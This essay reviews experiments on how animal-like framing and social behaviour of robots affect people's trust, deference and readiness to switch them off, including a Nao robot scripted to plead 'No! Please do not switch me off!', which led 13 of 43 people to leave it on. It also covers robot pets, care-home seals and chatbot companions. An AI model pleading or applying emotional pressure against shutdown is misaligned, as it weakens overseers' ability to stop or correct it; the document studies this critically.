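Online, 77 people read one of the descriptions beside a picture of NAO. Those who read the high-mind description attributed more mind to the robot, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. In a second online experiment, 62 people watched videos of NAO playing a puzzle game (another 170 had failed the attention checks). They attributed more mind to NAO when it behaved sociably, for example by saying "we" and looking at its partner, and this effect was slightly larger than that of the descriptions. The researchers then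 combined the two descriptions with the two kinds of behaviour in a laboratory, where 99 people played the game with NAO itself. Neither had a significant effect on perceived mind or on moral concern for the robot.

The paper's title says that framing and behaviour matter in virtual "but not real-world environments", which goes further than the data. In the laboratory, the high-mind description and the sociable behaviour each still raised perceived mind by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. Direct tests of whether the effects were smaller in person than online were not significant (p = 0.069 for the description and 0.107 for the behaviour). Framing probably matters less once people have a real robot to judge, because its movements, mistakes and voice give them other evidence. But the experiment was too small to establish this, let alone that framing stops mattering.

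If the same is true of animal framings, the low expectations in the survey of 165 robots could fade within an hour of working with one. That might help users calibrate their trust, provided the robot's behaviour shows how reliable it is. A company then couldn't rely on the word "dog" to keep users cautious.

In *Designing Man's New Best Friend*, de Visser, Topoglu and colleagues (2022) introduced Sony's robot dog Aibo to 29 people as either a "puppy" or a "robot", with or without fur. People in the puppy group gave it an average of 30.24 commands, compared with 24.17 in the robot group. The figures beside these averages appear to be standard errors, and if so, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a real difference would be hard to interpret, since people may repeat a command because they are enjoying themselves or because the dog hasn't responded. Participants told Aibo to sit,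 sing or come, and these commands don't measure deference because Aibo gave no advice for them to accept or reject.

### Robot dogs in public

People usually don't choose to meet a robot in a street or park, and they may care more about who sent it than about its shape. New York's police began trying out a Spot robot, nicknamed Digidog, in 2020 and retired it in 2021 after a public backlash, according to Scientific American's *The NYPD’s Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea*. In April 2023 the city's mayor announced its return. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) lists objections to police robots in several US cities, including their cost, possible danger and futuristic appearance, and the failure to involve affected communities. Critics called one robot "another danger for Black & Latino residents". Looking like a dog evidently didn't make the robot seem harmless, and it may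 have reminded people partly of police dogs.

People seem to respond better to a robot when they can see that a person is in charge. Hashimoto and colleagues describe an experiment by Elliott Hauser and others in which people had a better experience passing a four-legged robot when someone held it on a leash. The leash frames the robot as an animal and the person holding it as its handler. It may also reassure people simply because somebody is there to stop the robot. A person carrying a visible remote control would be a useful comparison.

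Driving the robot may have a similar effect. Park, Van de Zande and colleagues (2026), in *Pop-Up Encounters with Spot*, let visitors to a US shopping mall drive Spot around a small course for a median of three and a half minutes. Afterwards, the 753 people who completed the study rated their comfort with meeting a robot in a factory, home, hospital, office or disaster area 0.19 to 0.46 points higher on a five-point scale. The study had no comparison group that drove a different kind of robot or only answered the questions twice, so it can't show that the four-legged body, or even the driving, caused the change.

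After driving a robot in one setting, visitors also became more comfortable with robots in other settings. This matters for oversight because a few minutes of steering a robot round a mock living room gives little information about how safely it would run by itself in a hospital. Comfort that spreads this easily could make people accept useful robots sooner, but it could equally make them less watchful around bad ones.

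People's opinions of robots in public spaces may not match how they behave around them. In Hashimoto and colleagues' experiment, people rated one of Spot's two postures as safer, but posture made no detectable difference to how close they came to the robot or who crossed first. However, the researchers had told everyone to avoid a collision for their own safety, which may have made them equally careful with both postures.

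### Obeying and taking advice

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Singapore sent Spot, a dog-shaped robot, into parks with a loudspeaker to urge people to keep their distance. *Comply or resist?* uses this case to raise the question of how people respond to robots in law enforcement. Counting the people who moved apart would have given a first measure of their response, and comparing Spot with a human-shaped robot or a loudspeaker on a pole would have shown whether the dog shape made a difference.

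Experiments on whether people obey robots have concentrated on human likeness, and *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes their results as mixed. In one, people complied more often with a robot security guard when they perceived it as more human-like, but several experiments that varied robots' human likeness found no significant effect on compliance. Findings on robots' authority are also mixed. Even consistent results from this research wouldn't show whether people would obey a dog-shaped robot, since people may obey a guard dog for reasons that don't apply to a vacuum cleaner, though neither is human-like.

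The best evidence on reliance comes from *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which recorded how often people followed a robot dog's wrong answers. The experiment had no human-like or tool-like robot for comparison. Eighty students each searched an outdoor area with the robot dog for cubes that would help them decipher a code. A hidden operator made the dog either good or bad at finding the right cubes, and either attentive or indifferent to the student. The attentive dog followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, and lowered its head when the cube was useless.

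Each student then attempted nine visual puzzles, each with four possible answers. The robot walked to its recommended answer before the student chose. It was right on the first three puzzles and wrong on five of the remaining six. The researchers had warned the students that the robot was still learning, but the students did not find out which answers were correct.

Students who had worked with a competent dog followed its wrong answers about equally often whether or not it had been attentive. Students who had worked with an incompetent dog followed its wrong answers about as often as the competent dog's group did if it had been attentive, but less often if it had been indifferent. Trust ratings from the questionnaire showed the same pattern more clearly. The behavioural result is fragile because each group had only about 20 students and the key comparison was borderline significant (p =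 0.05).

If this finding holds up, it weakens the idea that people will supervise a dog-like machine as sensibly as they supervise a dog. Several students took the dog's attention as a sign of sophistication, although following someone around a yard is no evidence of skill at puzzles. Others forgave its errors because they made mistakes too. The students had seen the dog fail, but its friendly manner seems to have led them to discount those failures.

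The effect may depend little on the robot's resemblance to a dog. Manor and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which a robot resembling a desk lamp gained people's trust by leaning and looking towards them as they talked. A robot dog may give designers more ways to show attention, and users more practice at recognising it.

Manor and colleagues suggest applying their finding to a warehouse robot arm. If the arm leaned towards workers and gestured cheerfully, it might keep their trust when it made occasional errors. This is sensible only if the arm is mostly reliable. A safer design would make the arm look eager only when it was likely to be right.

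## Experiments on hurting animal-like robots and switching them off

Someone who rejects a robot's bad advice may still be slow or unwilling to switch it off. Researchers have studied this by asking people to turn off, strike or smash robots, some of them animal-like. The results concern delay, discomfort and refusal, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a robot mower is heading for a sandpit where a child is playing. A supervisor who feels bad about stopping it but presses the button at once has done the job. Waiting ten seconds may or may not be too long, depending on how far away the mower is, while refusing leaves it running.

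Most of the experiments measured how long people delayed before hurting a robot or switching it off, and several treated the delay as a sign of empathy. None of the experiments described here presented the same machine as an animal, as a person and as a tool.

### A robot cat that pleads

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) used the iCat, a 38 cm robot with a cat's face that can look happy, sad, angry or surprised. Each participant worked with it for eight minutes on Mastermind, a game of finding a hidden combination of colours. The robot's suggestions were either clever or poor. It was either agreeable, politely asking whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

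Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. The experimenter gave the order by walkie-talkie from another room, and the robot immediately began a scripted plea to stay on. The off switch was a dial that slowed the robot's speech until it stopped. Nobody pressed participants to continue, and they were free to leave the robot on. All 38 people in the analysis switched it off.

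| Average seconds until the robot was off | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Clever suggestions | 15.3 (8 people) | 34.5 (8 people) |
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 (11 people) | 17.7 (11 people) |

Cleverness (p = 0.048) and agreeableness (p = 0.015) had significant effects. But the 34.5-second average comes from eight people whose times varied a lot, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 15 to 54 seconds. Bartneck and colleagues advise treating the results "with great care" because the groups were so small. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average in every group, so almost all of the delay came before people began to turn it.

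The robot had the same cat's face and pleaded in every group. The experiment therefore shows an effect of the robot's behaviour, but it can't show whether people would have switched off a human-faced robot or a plain box any sooner, or how much of the delay the plea caused.

Bartneck and colleagues took the delay as a sign that people saw the clever, agreeable robot as more alive, but they didn't ask participants whether it seemed alive. People may just have been reluctant to erase something useful, as they might be with a long document. Enjoyment doesn't seem to explain the delay, since participants enjoyed the game less with the clever robot than with the less clever one. The measured delay also included any time they spent listening to the robot's plea.

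### Smashing robots with a hammer

An earlier experiment used a hammer instead of a dial. In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) had 25 design students play with a cheap crawling robot for three minutes, using a torch. The "smart" version followed the light, while the "stupid" version wandered about because one of its sensors was turned down. A computer then reported that the robot hadn't evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter handed the student a hammer and said the robot had to die immediately, before it could pass on its genes. If students hesitated, the experimenter told them that killing it was absolutely necessary.

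Students hit the stupid robot 9.6 times on average and the smart one 3.4 times (p = 0.045). They had to keep hitting until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out, so a low count could mean a single hard blow rather than restraint. In the videos, some students seemed to use just enough force to stop the robot, while others hit it once and hard, which the researchers thought might be a mercy killing. The number of hits did not correlate significantly with the number of pieces the robot broke into.

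The experiment had other problems, most of which the researchers describe frankly:

- In a pre-test with 16 students, the stupid robot scored slightly higher for intelligence than the smart one, so the researchers had to make it worse before the main experiment.
- A camera fault lost the sound, which meant that they couldn't measure hesitation or count how often the experimenter had to insist.
- They added gender to the analysis after noticing that women and men used the hammer differently. This left five to nine people in each group, and there were no robots left to test more.
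- The smart robot may have seemed more expensive.

Almost all the students giggled or laughed while destroying the robot, and several said they felt bad about it. One called the robot "innocent". Both versions were small crawling machines, so this experiment doesn't test animal framing either.

### A toy insect called Frank

In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) showed 101 people a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, which was either moving or still. Some participants then read a story about the robot, something like a pet's biography. The experimenter fixed the toy to a board, handed participants a mallet and told them to strike it.

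In one story, the toy was named Frank and was friendly, easily distracted and fond of running around. Frank sometimes escaped and had recently played with "other bugs". In the other, the toy was an "object" that had been moving around the lab for months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. A third group of participants read no story.

People hesitated for 5.4 seconds on average after reading about Frank, 6.1 seconds after reading about the object and 3.5 seconds with no story. This directly compares a creature-like framing with little framing, but it only weakly supports the idea that the creature matters, because the object story had no name or personality and worked at least as well. However, an object that wanders off and behaves oddly is also a bit like an animal. The tests were also one-tailed, meaning they looked for a difference in only one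 direction. With two-tailed tests, both p-values would be about 0.09.

Stories made a clear difference only when the toy was still. People then hesitated for 6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 seconds without one. When the toy moved, they hesitated for 5.1 seconds with a story and 4.4 without. Darling and colleagues suggest that some participants disliked insects, and several mentioned cockroaches or bugs. Another possibility is that the toy's simple movements disappointed people who had read about its adventures. If dislike is the explanation, an animal framing won't always protect a machine, because people are willing to hit some animals.

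To find out whether empathy caused the hesitation, the researchers had participants fill in three parts of a standard questionnaire, which measured empathic concern (a tendency to feel compassion for others), identification with fictional characters, and anxiety when others suffer. The half of participants with more empathic concern hesitated for 6.4 seconds on average and the other half for 3.6, while the other two traits made no significant difference. Among people who saw a motionless toy, empathic concern was correlated with hesitation if they had read a story (0.37) but not if they hadn't (−0.12).

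The correlation between compassion and hesitation is the best evidence in these experiments that people delay partly out of empathy. If they had hesitated only because the toy looked expensive, compassionate people would have had no obvious reason to hesitate longer. Darling told Lalji (2015), in *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, that people with high empathy "responded hugely to the framing", but the correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in hesitation ranks. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the experiment, so hesitating over Frank may have affected how compassionate they said they were.

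Darling and colleagues recorded each refusal as a delay one second longer than the longest actual delay, and they don't report how many people refused. The number of refusals would be more useful for oversight than the average delays.

### What people think about while they hesitate

Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people to hit a robot. Participants first spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a human-shaped robot 120 cm tall, which performed some movements and helped them write a shopping list. The experimenter then gave them safety goggles and a metal mallet, claimed that Pepper was shatterproof, and asked them to hit it hard on the head once. Anyone who stood up to do it had to hand the mallet back, so nobody hit the robot. Three people refused. Riddoch and Cross analysed interviews with 65 participants.

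| What people mentioned | Number out of 65 |
|---|---|
| Needing time to take in the task | 30 |
| The robot's cost | 25 |
| The waste of breaking it | 19 |
| Surprise at the mallet or its weight | 18 |
| A feeling of connection with Pepper | 16 |
| Worry that the robot would react | 13 |
| How to do the most damage | 7 |

A stopwatch would have recorded the same hesitation in people planning how to do the most damage as in people who felt connected to Pepper. An average delay therefore can't measure empathy unless researchers also rule out confusion, cost and surprise. This would be a particular problem in a test of animal framing, because calling a robot a pet might make people feel more sympathy for it but also make it seem like a cheap toy, and the two effects on hesitation could cancel out.

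Thirty-seven participants said they hadn't wanted to hit Pepper but thought the experiment required it. One said they would have refused if they had been visiting the experimenter's home and the robot had been the experimenter's own. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate how often people would refuse when no one in authority is telling them to go ahead.

A few participants compared hitting Pepper to hitting a puppy, a pet or an animal, and five compared it to hitting a child. Those who mentioned animals were thinking of Pepper's vulnerability and inability to fight back, not its looks. People can evidently think of a human-shaped robot as an animal when someone asks them to hurt it. By the same reasoning, a sturdy robot dog that looks able to defend itself might get less sympathy than its animal shape suggests.

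### When the robot objects

Every iCat pleaded, so that experiment couldn't show what difference a plea makes. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this with the human-shaped robot Nao in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*. They analysed data from 85 people, mostly students, who spent about ten minutes planning a week of activities with Nao and answering its questions. Nao was either sociable, with jokes and personal stories, or businesslike. A loudspeaker voice then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half the sessions, Nao responded "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

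Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 (30%) left Nao on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. The true rate after an objection could plausibly be from 19% to 45%, but such a large difference between the groups is very unlikely to be chance. Whether Nao had been sociable or businesslike had no significant effect on the decision.

When Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people why they had left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Three mentioned having a free choice. An animal-like robot could evoke pity without words, for example by whimpering. People might worry less about acting against its will, if they think animals feel more than they plan. This is only a guess, because no one in the experiment saw an animal-like robot.

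People who switched Nao off took 10.0 seconds on average when it objected and 4.7 seconds when it didn't. The delay after an objection was longer when Nao had been businesslike (14.4 seconds) than when it had been sociable (6.2 seconds), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Surprise may explain this, since an emotional outburst is less expected from a robot that has been businesslike for ten minutes. The averages also exclude people who left the robot on, who were presumably among the most reluctant to switch it off. If a framing made hesitant people refuse altogether, the average delay could fall even though oversight had got worse.

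The voice had offered a choice, so leaving Nao on wasn't disobedience, and it didn't harm anyone. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), by contrast, 106 students had clear instructions from the start to turn Nao off after a task. When they were about to do so, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Seventy-one turned it off, and the other 35 (33%) declined or asked the experimenter what to do.

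The 33% includes people who only asked for guidance, which weakens the apparent replication of the 2018 result. The experimenter, behind a partition in the same room, assured them that turning Nao off was safe and wouldn't harm it. The robot was off by the end of every session, so for oversight these cases were delays rather than refusals. In a workplace, a short reassurance from a colleague might solve the problem, but someone alone at home with a robot would have nobody to ask.

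Őrsi and colleagues also varied the user's role, which is one way a framing can affect people. Ten of the 35 students who supervised the robot didn't turn it off at first, compared with 13 of the 38 who worked with it as equals and 12 of the 33 who only talked with it. These differences could easily be due to chance. With groups this small, the experiment would probably have missed any effect smaller than a drop from 34% to about 8%, so it doesn't show that roles are unimportant. It also didn't test the role of a pet owner, who has authority over the animal and a duty to care for it.

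The evidence is weaker for the claim that people with positive attitudes to robots are more likely to leave them on. In a simple comparison, students who turned the Nao robot off and those who left it on did not differ significantly in their negative attitudes to robots (p = 0.388). The effect appeared only in a statistical model that the researchers chose after trying several versions.

### Are cats easier to switch off?

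All 38 people switched off the cat-faced iCat, whereas about a third of those who heard Nao's plea didn't switch it off, at least at first. The experiments differed in too many other ways to show whether people find it easier to switch off an animal-like robot than a human-like one. The iCat participants had orders to switch the robot off, while those in the 2018 Nao experiment had a choice. Participants in the 2024 experiment also had orders, but asking for guidance counted as not turning the robot off, whereas in the iCat experiment it would probably have counted as delay. The iCat sample was also so small that the true refusal rate could be as high as about 8%.

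According to the original paper, the iCat participants were alone with the robot and could have left it on, but Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* reports that an observing scientist forced them to turn it off.

Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Bartneck and others modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which people were ordered to give what they believed were electric shocks to another person. Bartneck's experiment replaced the victim with a robot. Every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, although many felt uncomfortable and showed compassion, so discomfort is a poor guide to whether people will refuse an order. In the matching version with a human victim, 40% went up to the maximum.

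### Falling asleep or dying

Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, varied how an industrial robotic arm moved as it shut down. Forty students each sorted screws for about two minutes while the arm leaned over and appeared to watch. A researcher then asked them to switch it off "to prevent overheating". For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, it slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped.

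When asked to describe the experience, 17 of the 20 students who saw the sudden stop used negative terms, such as "dying" or "lifeless", and one called it "tragic". Only three of the 20 who saw the slow version used negative terms. Most of the others in that group said that the arm was resting or going to sleep.

Oberlender and Erel measured discomfort after the button press, when it could no longer affect the decision to press, and didn't measure hesitation or refusal. The unpleasantness could make people slower to use the button next time, but each student pressed it only once. The slow version also made the arm seem more intelligent and more alive (3.09 out of 5, compared with 2.68). If Bartneck and colleagues are right that people hesitate to switch off machines that seem alive, a gentle shutdown could be more pleasant but make the next one harder.

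Neither version presented the arm as an animal, but curling up to sleep is an obvious movement to give a robot dog. An animal framing might make a routine shutdown easier if people think of it as putting the dog to bed. People might also find it easier to shut a robot down to prevent overheating than to erase its memory, because only the first is good for the robot. A slow shutdown would be dangerous in an emergency, so a robot needs a separate stop button that takes effect immediately, even if the result looks sad.

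### Leaving a chatbot

For chatbots, the nearest comparison is ending a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell message. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of six conditions, aiming for 200 people in each, and asked how they felt immediately after the chatbot replied to their goodbye.

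Leaving a chat is much less drastic than switching off a robot, because the user can return later and the model keeps running for everyone else. People may also leave because they have finished, rather than to correct the system. Cancelling an AI agent's task halfway through or permanently deleting a companion with all its memories would be more like a shutdown. Deletion would be the closer match to the iCat experiment, because participants believed they were erasing a personality forever.

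### What delay, discomfort and refusal mean for oversight

Discomfort is the easiest of the three outcomes to produce. Horstmann and colleagues cite research in which videos of someone torturing Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot, increased viewers' physical arousal. In a brain-scanning study, some regions involved in emotion showed similar activity when people watched Pleo being mistreated and when they watched a person being mistreated. Oberlender and Erel cite a 2023 study by Wieringa and others in which people felt guiltier after destroying a robot than an unresponsive object. These findings don't show that the people in the studies would have left a dangerous machine running.

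Discomfort could still weaken oversight gradually. A supervisor who hates using the stop button may start to avoid situations that require it, or may watch the machine less closely so as not to notice its mistakes. These experiments can't show whether that happens, because each involved only one session. Őrsi and colleagues found that students who felt more tension after Nao's plea were less likely to turn it off. But they measured the tension after the students had decided, so the difficulty of deciding may have caused it.

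The harm a delay can do depends on what the machine is doing. The longest and shortest average delays with the iCat differed by nearly 23 seconds, and in that time a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel about 11 metres. That could be dangerous near a staircase but harmless in an empty warehouse. A delay can be useful if the person uses it to check whether the machine needs to stop, but the experiments usually gave participants nothing to check.

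Refusing to switch a robot off is the only outcome that defeats oversight outright, and the best evidence on it comes from human-shaped robots. When the robot made one short plea, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with 1 of 42 when it made none. Even without knowing whether animal framing matters, designers can make sure that a machine never pleads, whimpers or argues in its own interest when someone tries to stop it. It could still warn the user about a real danger, such as dropping a load if its motors lose power.

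But the 13 people had no reason to switch Nao off beyond a suggestion. They might have behaved differently if the robot had been about to spill boiling water. So these experiments don't show how often people would refuse to stop a machine that was causing harm, whatever its shape.

### The missing experiment

A proper test would present the same machine as a pet, a person or a tool and give people a real reason to stop it. Researchers could use a plain wheeled robot that carries parcels and introduce it as a pet called Biscuit, an assistant called Daniel or a parcel carrier. It would move and sound the same in all three groups. Each participant would supervise it for half an hour and earn a bonus for every parcel that arrived undamaged. At some point, the robot would start crushing parcels, and every second of delay in stopping it would cost money.

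Participants might fail to stop the robot because they were reluctant or because they hadn't noticed the problem. To separate these explanations, half of them would get an alarm making clear that the robot was faulty and needed to be switched off. If the pet group did worse only without the alarm, the framing would have affected how closely people watched the robot, not their willingness to stop it. In other sessions, the robot would behave strangely but do its job properly, so participants would also lose money if a framing made them stop every robot that behaved oddly.

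The researchers should also have half the robots make the same distressed sound when someone reaches for the switch, while the other half stay silent. The sound might have more effect from a robot called Biscuit than from one called a parcel carrier, even if the name alone had no effect. Because erasing the iCat was permanent, some participants should believe that switching the robot off would delete everything it had learned, while others should know that they could restart it in a minute.

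The main result would be the share of people who never stopped the robot, with delay and discomfort reported separately. Detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 20% would take about 200 people per group. The three framings would therefore need about 600 people before adding the other variations, roughly seven times as many as in the 2018 Nao experiment. Sörengård's 2024 thesis, which Oberlender and Erel cite, examined how a robot's "entity type" and the position of its button influence users' decisions, so parts of this design may have a precedent.

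An online version would be much cheaper. Participants could supervise a software agent that starts spending their bonus on useless purchases, with a cancel button always on the screen. The researchers should then repeat the most important comparison with a physical robot, because Wallkötter and colleagues found no significant effects of framing once people met a robot in person.

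## What happens when people live with animal-like machines

Most people in the switching-off experiments had known their robot for ten minutes or less. Someone who keeps a robot pet for years has time to become attached to it, and might then be slower to correct it, replace it or send it somewhere dangerous. The long-term evidence comes mainly from owners' forum posts, trials in care homes and interviews with soldiers. None of these studies presented the same machine as an animal to some people and as a person or a tool to others, so they can show that people bond with animal-like machines, but not how much of the bond comes from the animal framing.

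### What AIBO's owners wrote

AIBO, the robot dog that Sony launched in 1999, could chase a ball, whine, wag its tail and take pictures with a camera in its nose. Its plastic body left little doubt that it was a machine. Sony nevertheless advertised it as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", according to Sparrow's *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002).

In *Hardware companions?* (2003), Friedman, Kahn and Hagman analysed 6,438 posts in online AIBO forums to find out how owners saw the robot dog. The figure for moral standing below comes from Kahn, Kanda and colleagues' *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012).

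| How forum members described AIBO | Share |
|---|---|
| As technology | 75% |
| As having mental states | 60% |
| As a social companion | 59% |
| As lifelike | 49% |
| As having moral standing | 12% |

If the first two figures are shares of the same group, at least 35% of its members both called AIBO technology and credited it with a mind. One member was initially interested in the technology but came to see their AIBO, Spaz, as part of the family and "more of a person to me". An animal framing evidently doesn't stop owners from thinking of a machine in human terms.

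Moral standing covered blame as well as rights and respect. Its low share fits the prediction that people hold an animal-like machine less responsible, although a toy that chases a ball does little that its owner could blame it for. The figures also count only what people chose to write, so a member who never mentioned AIBO's rights may still have thought it cruel to kick one. People who join a forum about their robot dog are probably also keener on it than the average buyer.

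### A robot dog and a real one

Children seem much more willing to give AIBO moral standing. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, Gail Melson and others compared how children treated AIBO and a living dog. By the experiment's measure, 76% of the children gave AIBO moral standing, compared with 86% for the dog. Nearly half the children petted the robot gently at least once, despite its metallic surface, and they were no more likely to approve of hitting AIBO than of hitting the dog. Older children tended to see the robot as less real.

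The gap between 76% of children and 12% in the forums may be due more to the questions than to age. The researchers asked the children directly, whereas forum members had to raise the subject themselves. Two of the five moral questions were whether it would be OK to throw AIBO in the garbage or destroy it. AIBO cost about $1,500, and Kahn and colleagues point out that someone might also object to destroying an expensive computer because it would be a waste.

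Kahn and colleagues asked children whether it was all right to put Robovie, a human-shaped robot, in a closet, then asked the same about a person and a broom. The AIBO experiment had no such comparisons, so it shows that children saw a robot dog as similar to a real dog, but not whether they would have seen a robot butler or a robot vacuum cleaner as equally similar.

Marian Banks and colleagues made a similar comparison with nursing-home residents in 2008. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, they divided 38 residents of three homes in St Louis into three groups. One group had weekly half-hour visits from Sparky, a trained therapy dog, another had the same visits from AIBO, and the third had no visits from either. After seven weeks, residents in both visited groups felt less lonely and more attached to the dog or robot than residents in the third group, as Medical Xpress reported in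 *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008). The two visited groups did not differ significantly on either measure.

The trial was too small to show that a robot dog is as good as a real one. With about 13 people in each group, it would have reliably detected only very large differences, of more than one standard deviation. "Attachment" here meant a high score on a questionnaire adapted from one for pet owners, after less than four hours with the robot or dog. People gave AIBO lower scores than Sparky on the questions about animal rights and welfare, which fits the forum posts, where many people expressed affection and few mentioned rights. The attachment scores didn't correlate with the changes in loneliness, so something else about the visits may have helped, such as having an event to look forward to.

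### Paro with the power off

Paro is a furry robot modelled on a baby harp seal. It moves its flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and responds to touch and sound. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested it with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned nine homes to Paro, ten to a Paro with its robotic features disabled, and nine to usual care. Residents in the first two groups had 15 minutes alone with the seal three times a week for ten weeks. Researchers then coded videos of each resident, and staff rated how agitated each had been.

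| Result after ten weeks | Active Paro compared with disabled Paro | Active Paro compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (effect size 0.61) | No comparison possible |
| Talking | More (0.29) | No comparison possible |
| Pleasure | No significant difference | More (0.20) |
| Agitation on video | No significant difference | Less (0.12) |
| Agitation rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

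An effect size of 0.2 is small, so Paro's benefits were modest even compared with usual care. Compared with a motionless seal, the moving seal mainly increased attention. The trial doesn't prove that the two were equally good for people's mood, since the difference in pleasure favoured the moving seal and might be real.

Both versions looked like a seal, so the trial tested animal-like behaviour and kept the animal framing constant. A third object, such as a heated cushion that moved when stroked, would have shown whether the seal shape mattered. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026), a newer trial in Japanese care homes, can't show this either, because it only compared an hour with Paro once a week with an hour three times a week, for a month. It left out an untreated group because so many earlier studies had supported Paro, which is a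 doubtful reason given Moyle and colleagues' results.

Care-home trials measure comfort, and Paro gives no advice that a resident could follow or reject. Machines that do a job provide more useful evidence about trust and oversight.

### Vacuum cleaners and bomb-disposal robots

People also bond with machines that nobody sells as pets. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners name them, decorate them and mourn them when they stop working, according to Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*. Resembling an animal may still strengthen the bond. In a comparison of forum posts about AIBO, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the iPad, the AIBO posts contained the most language that treated the device as a living being. But AIBO's makers wanted it to seem alive in every respect, so its shape may explain only part of the difference.

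Such bonds matter for oversight if they change what people do with the machine. Julie Carpenter, then at the University of Washington, asked 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists about their robots in interviews published in 2013. Many had named their robot, and some had painted the name on its side. They described anger, frustration and sometimes sadness when an explosion destroyed one. Yet they told her the chance of losing the robot didn't affect whether they sent it into danger.

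The interviews with soldiers are the most reassuring evidence on attachment and use, but they could have missed some hesitation. A soldier who hesitated to risk a robot would have a strong professional reason not to admit it, and interviews can't detect a delay of a few seconds. The soldiers' account is still believable, because the alternative to sending the robot was often to send a person.

Joel Garreau reported in *The Washington Post* in 2007 that a US Army colonel in charge of testing a mine-clearing robot, who had no such reason to continue, had called off the test as inhumane. The robot was about five feet long and modelled on a stick insect. It was built to clear mines by stepping on them, and it lost a leg each time. It was dragging itself along on its last leg when the colonel stopped the test. One anecdote can't establish a rule, but together with Carpenter's interviews it suggests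 that sympathy affects decisions mainly when little else is at stake. The animal shape may have contributed, although a wheeled robot losing its wheels one by one might also have looked pitiful.

Owners of household robots seem reluctant to have them replaced. Kate Darling has described Roomba owners who turned down a new machine and asked for their own to be repaired and returned. This preference is usually harmless. But suppose a company finds that the batteries in 10,000 robot vacuums can catch fire, and offers every owner a new machine. If 500 owners keep using the old one because it is "theirs", their attachment has created a safety problem that a warning may not solve. The company could avoid much of this problem by moving the old robot's name, map and stickers to the new one, or by replacing only the battery.

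There is even less evidence on whether owners correct machines they love. Sparrow mentions a flourishing subculture of AIBO owners who altered its programming. He presumes that they had no illusions about what AIBO was. He may be right, but an owner could also rewrite a robot dog's software because they cared about it. Either way, these owners were willing to change how an animal-like machine behaved. Nobody seems to have tracked how often a group of owners scolded, overruled, reset or switched off a robot pet over a period of months. Robot makers could easily do this from usage logs, and could check whether owners who had named the robot switched it off less often.

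### When the company ends support

Sony stopped repairing its AIBO robot dogs in 2014. Former Sony engineers at a company called A-Fun took over some of the repairs, but the only source of spare parts was other AIBOs. From 2015 they held funerals at a Buddhist temple in Chiba prefecture, near Tokyo, for dogs whose owners had given them up, and took parts from the dogs only after the ceremony. By 2018 the temple had held services for about 800 of them.

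These funerals do not prove that the owners thought their dogs had been alive, because Japanese temples also hold memorial services for dolls and broken sewing needles. A funeral for an AIBO can express gratitude to a useful or beloved object without implying that it had feelings. After a ceremony, people who might have refused to let an engineer take their dog apart agreed to it, and the parts kept other people's dogs running. This bears on oversight because a respectful way to end a machine's use may make attached owners more willing to end it. Similarly, a slow shutdown in Oberlender and Erel's experiment made switching off a robotic arm less unpleasant.

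Chatbot users can lose a companion while the app keeps working. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues on two such losses. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which many users found colder and less flattering. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from the Replika and ChatGPT forums on Reddit from the 30 days before and after each change.

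| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. The rise in negative posts was about twice as large for Replika, which people use for intimate relationships. Some of that rise must be ordinary annoyance at losing a feature, but posts expressing sadness or anger about loss also increased, so annoyance doesn't explain all of it. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are a self-selected group and that counting words such as "depressed" can't replace a clinical assessment.

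Neither chatbot was animal-like, so the comparison with AIBO can't show whether people grieve more for a robot dog or for a human-like companion. It does suggest that control over the machine matters. AIBO owners could keep the same dog, with the same habits, until it broke, and could then look for someone to repair it, whereas ChatGPT users had no copy of the old model to keep.

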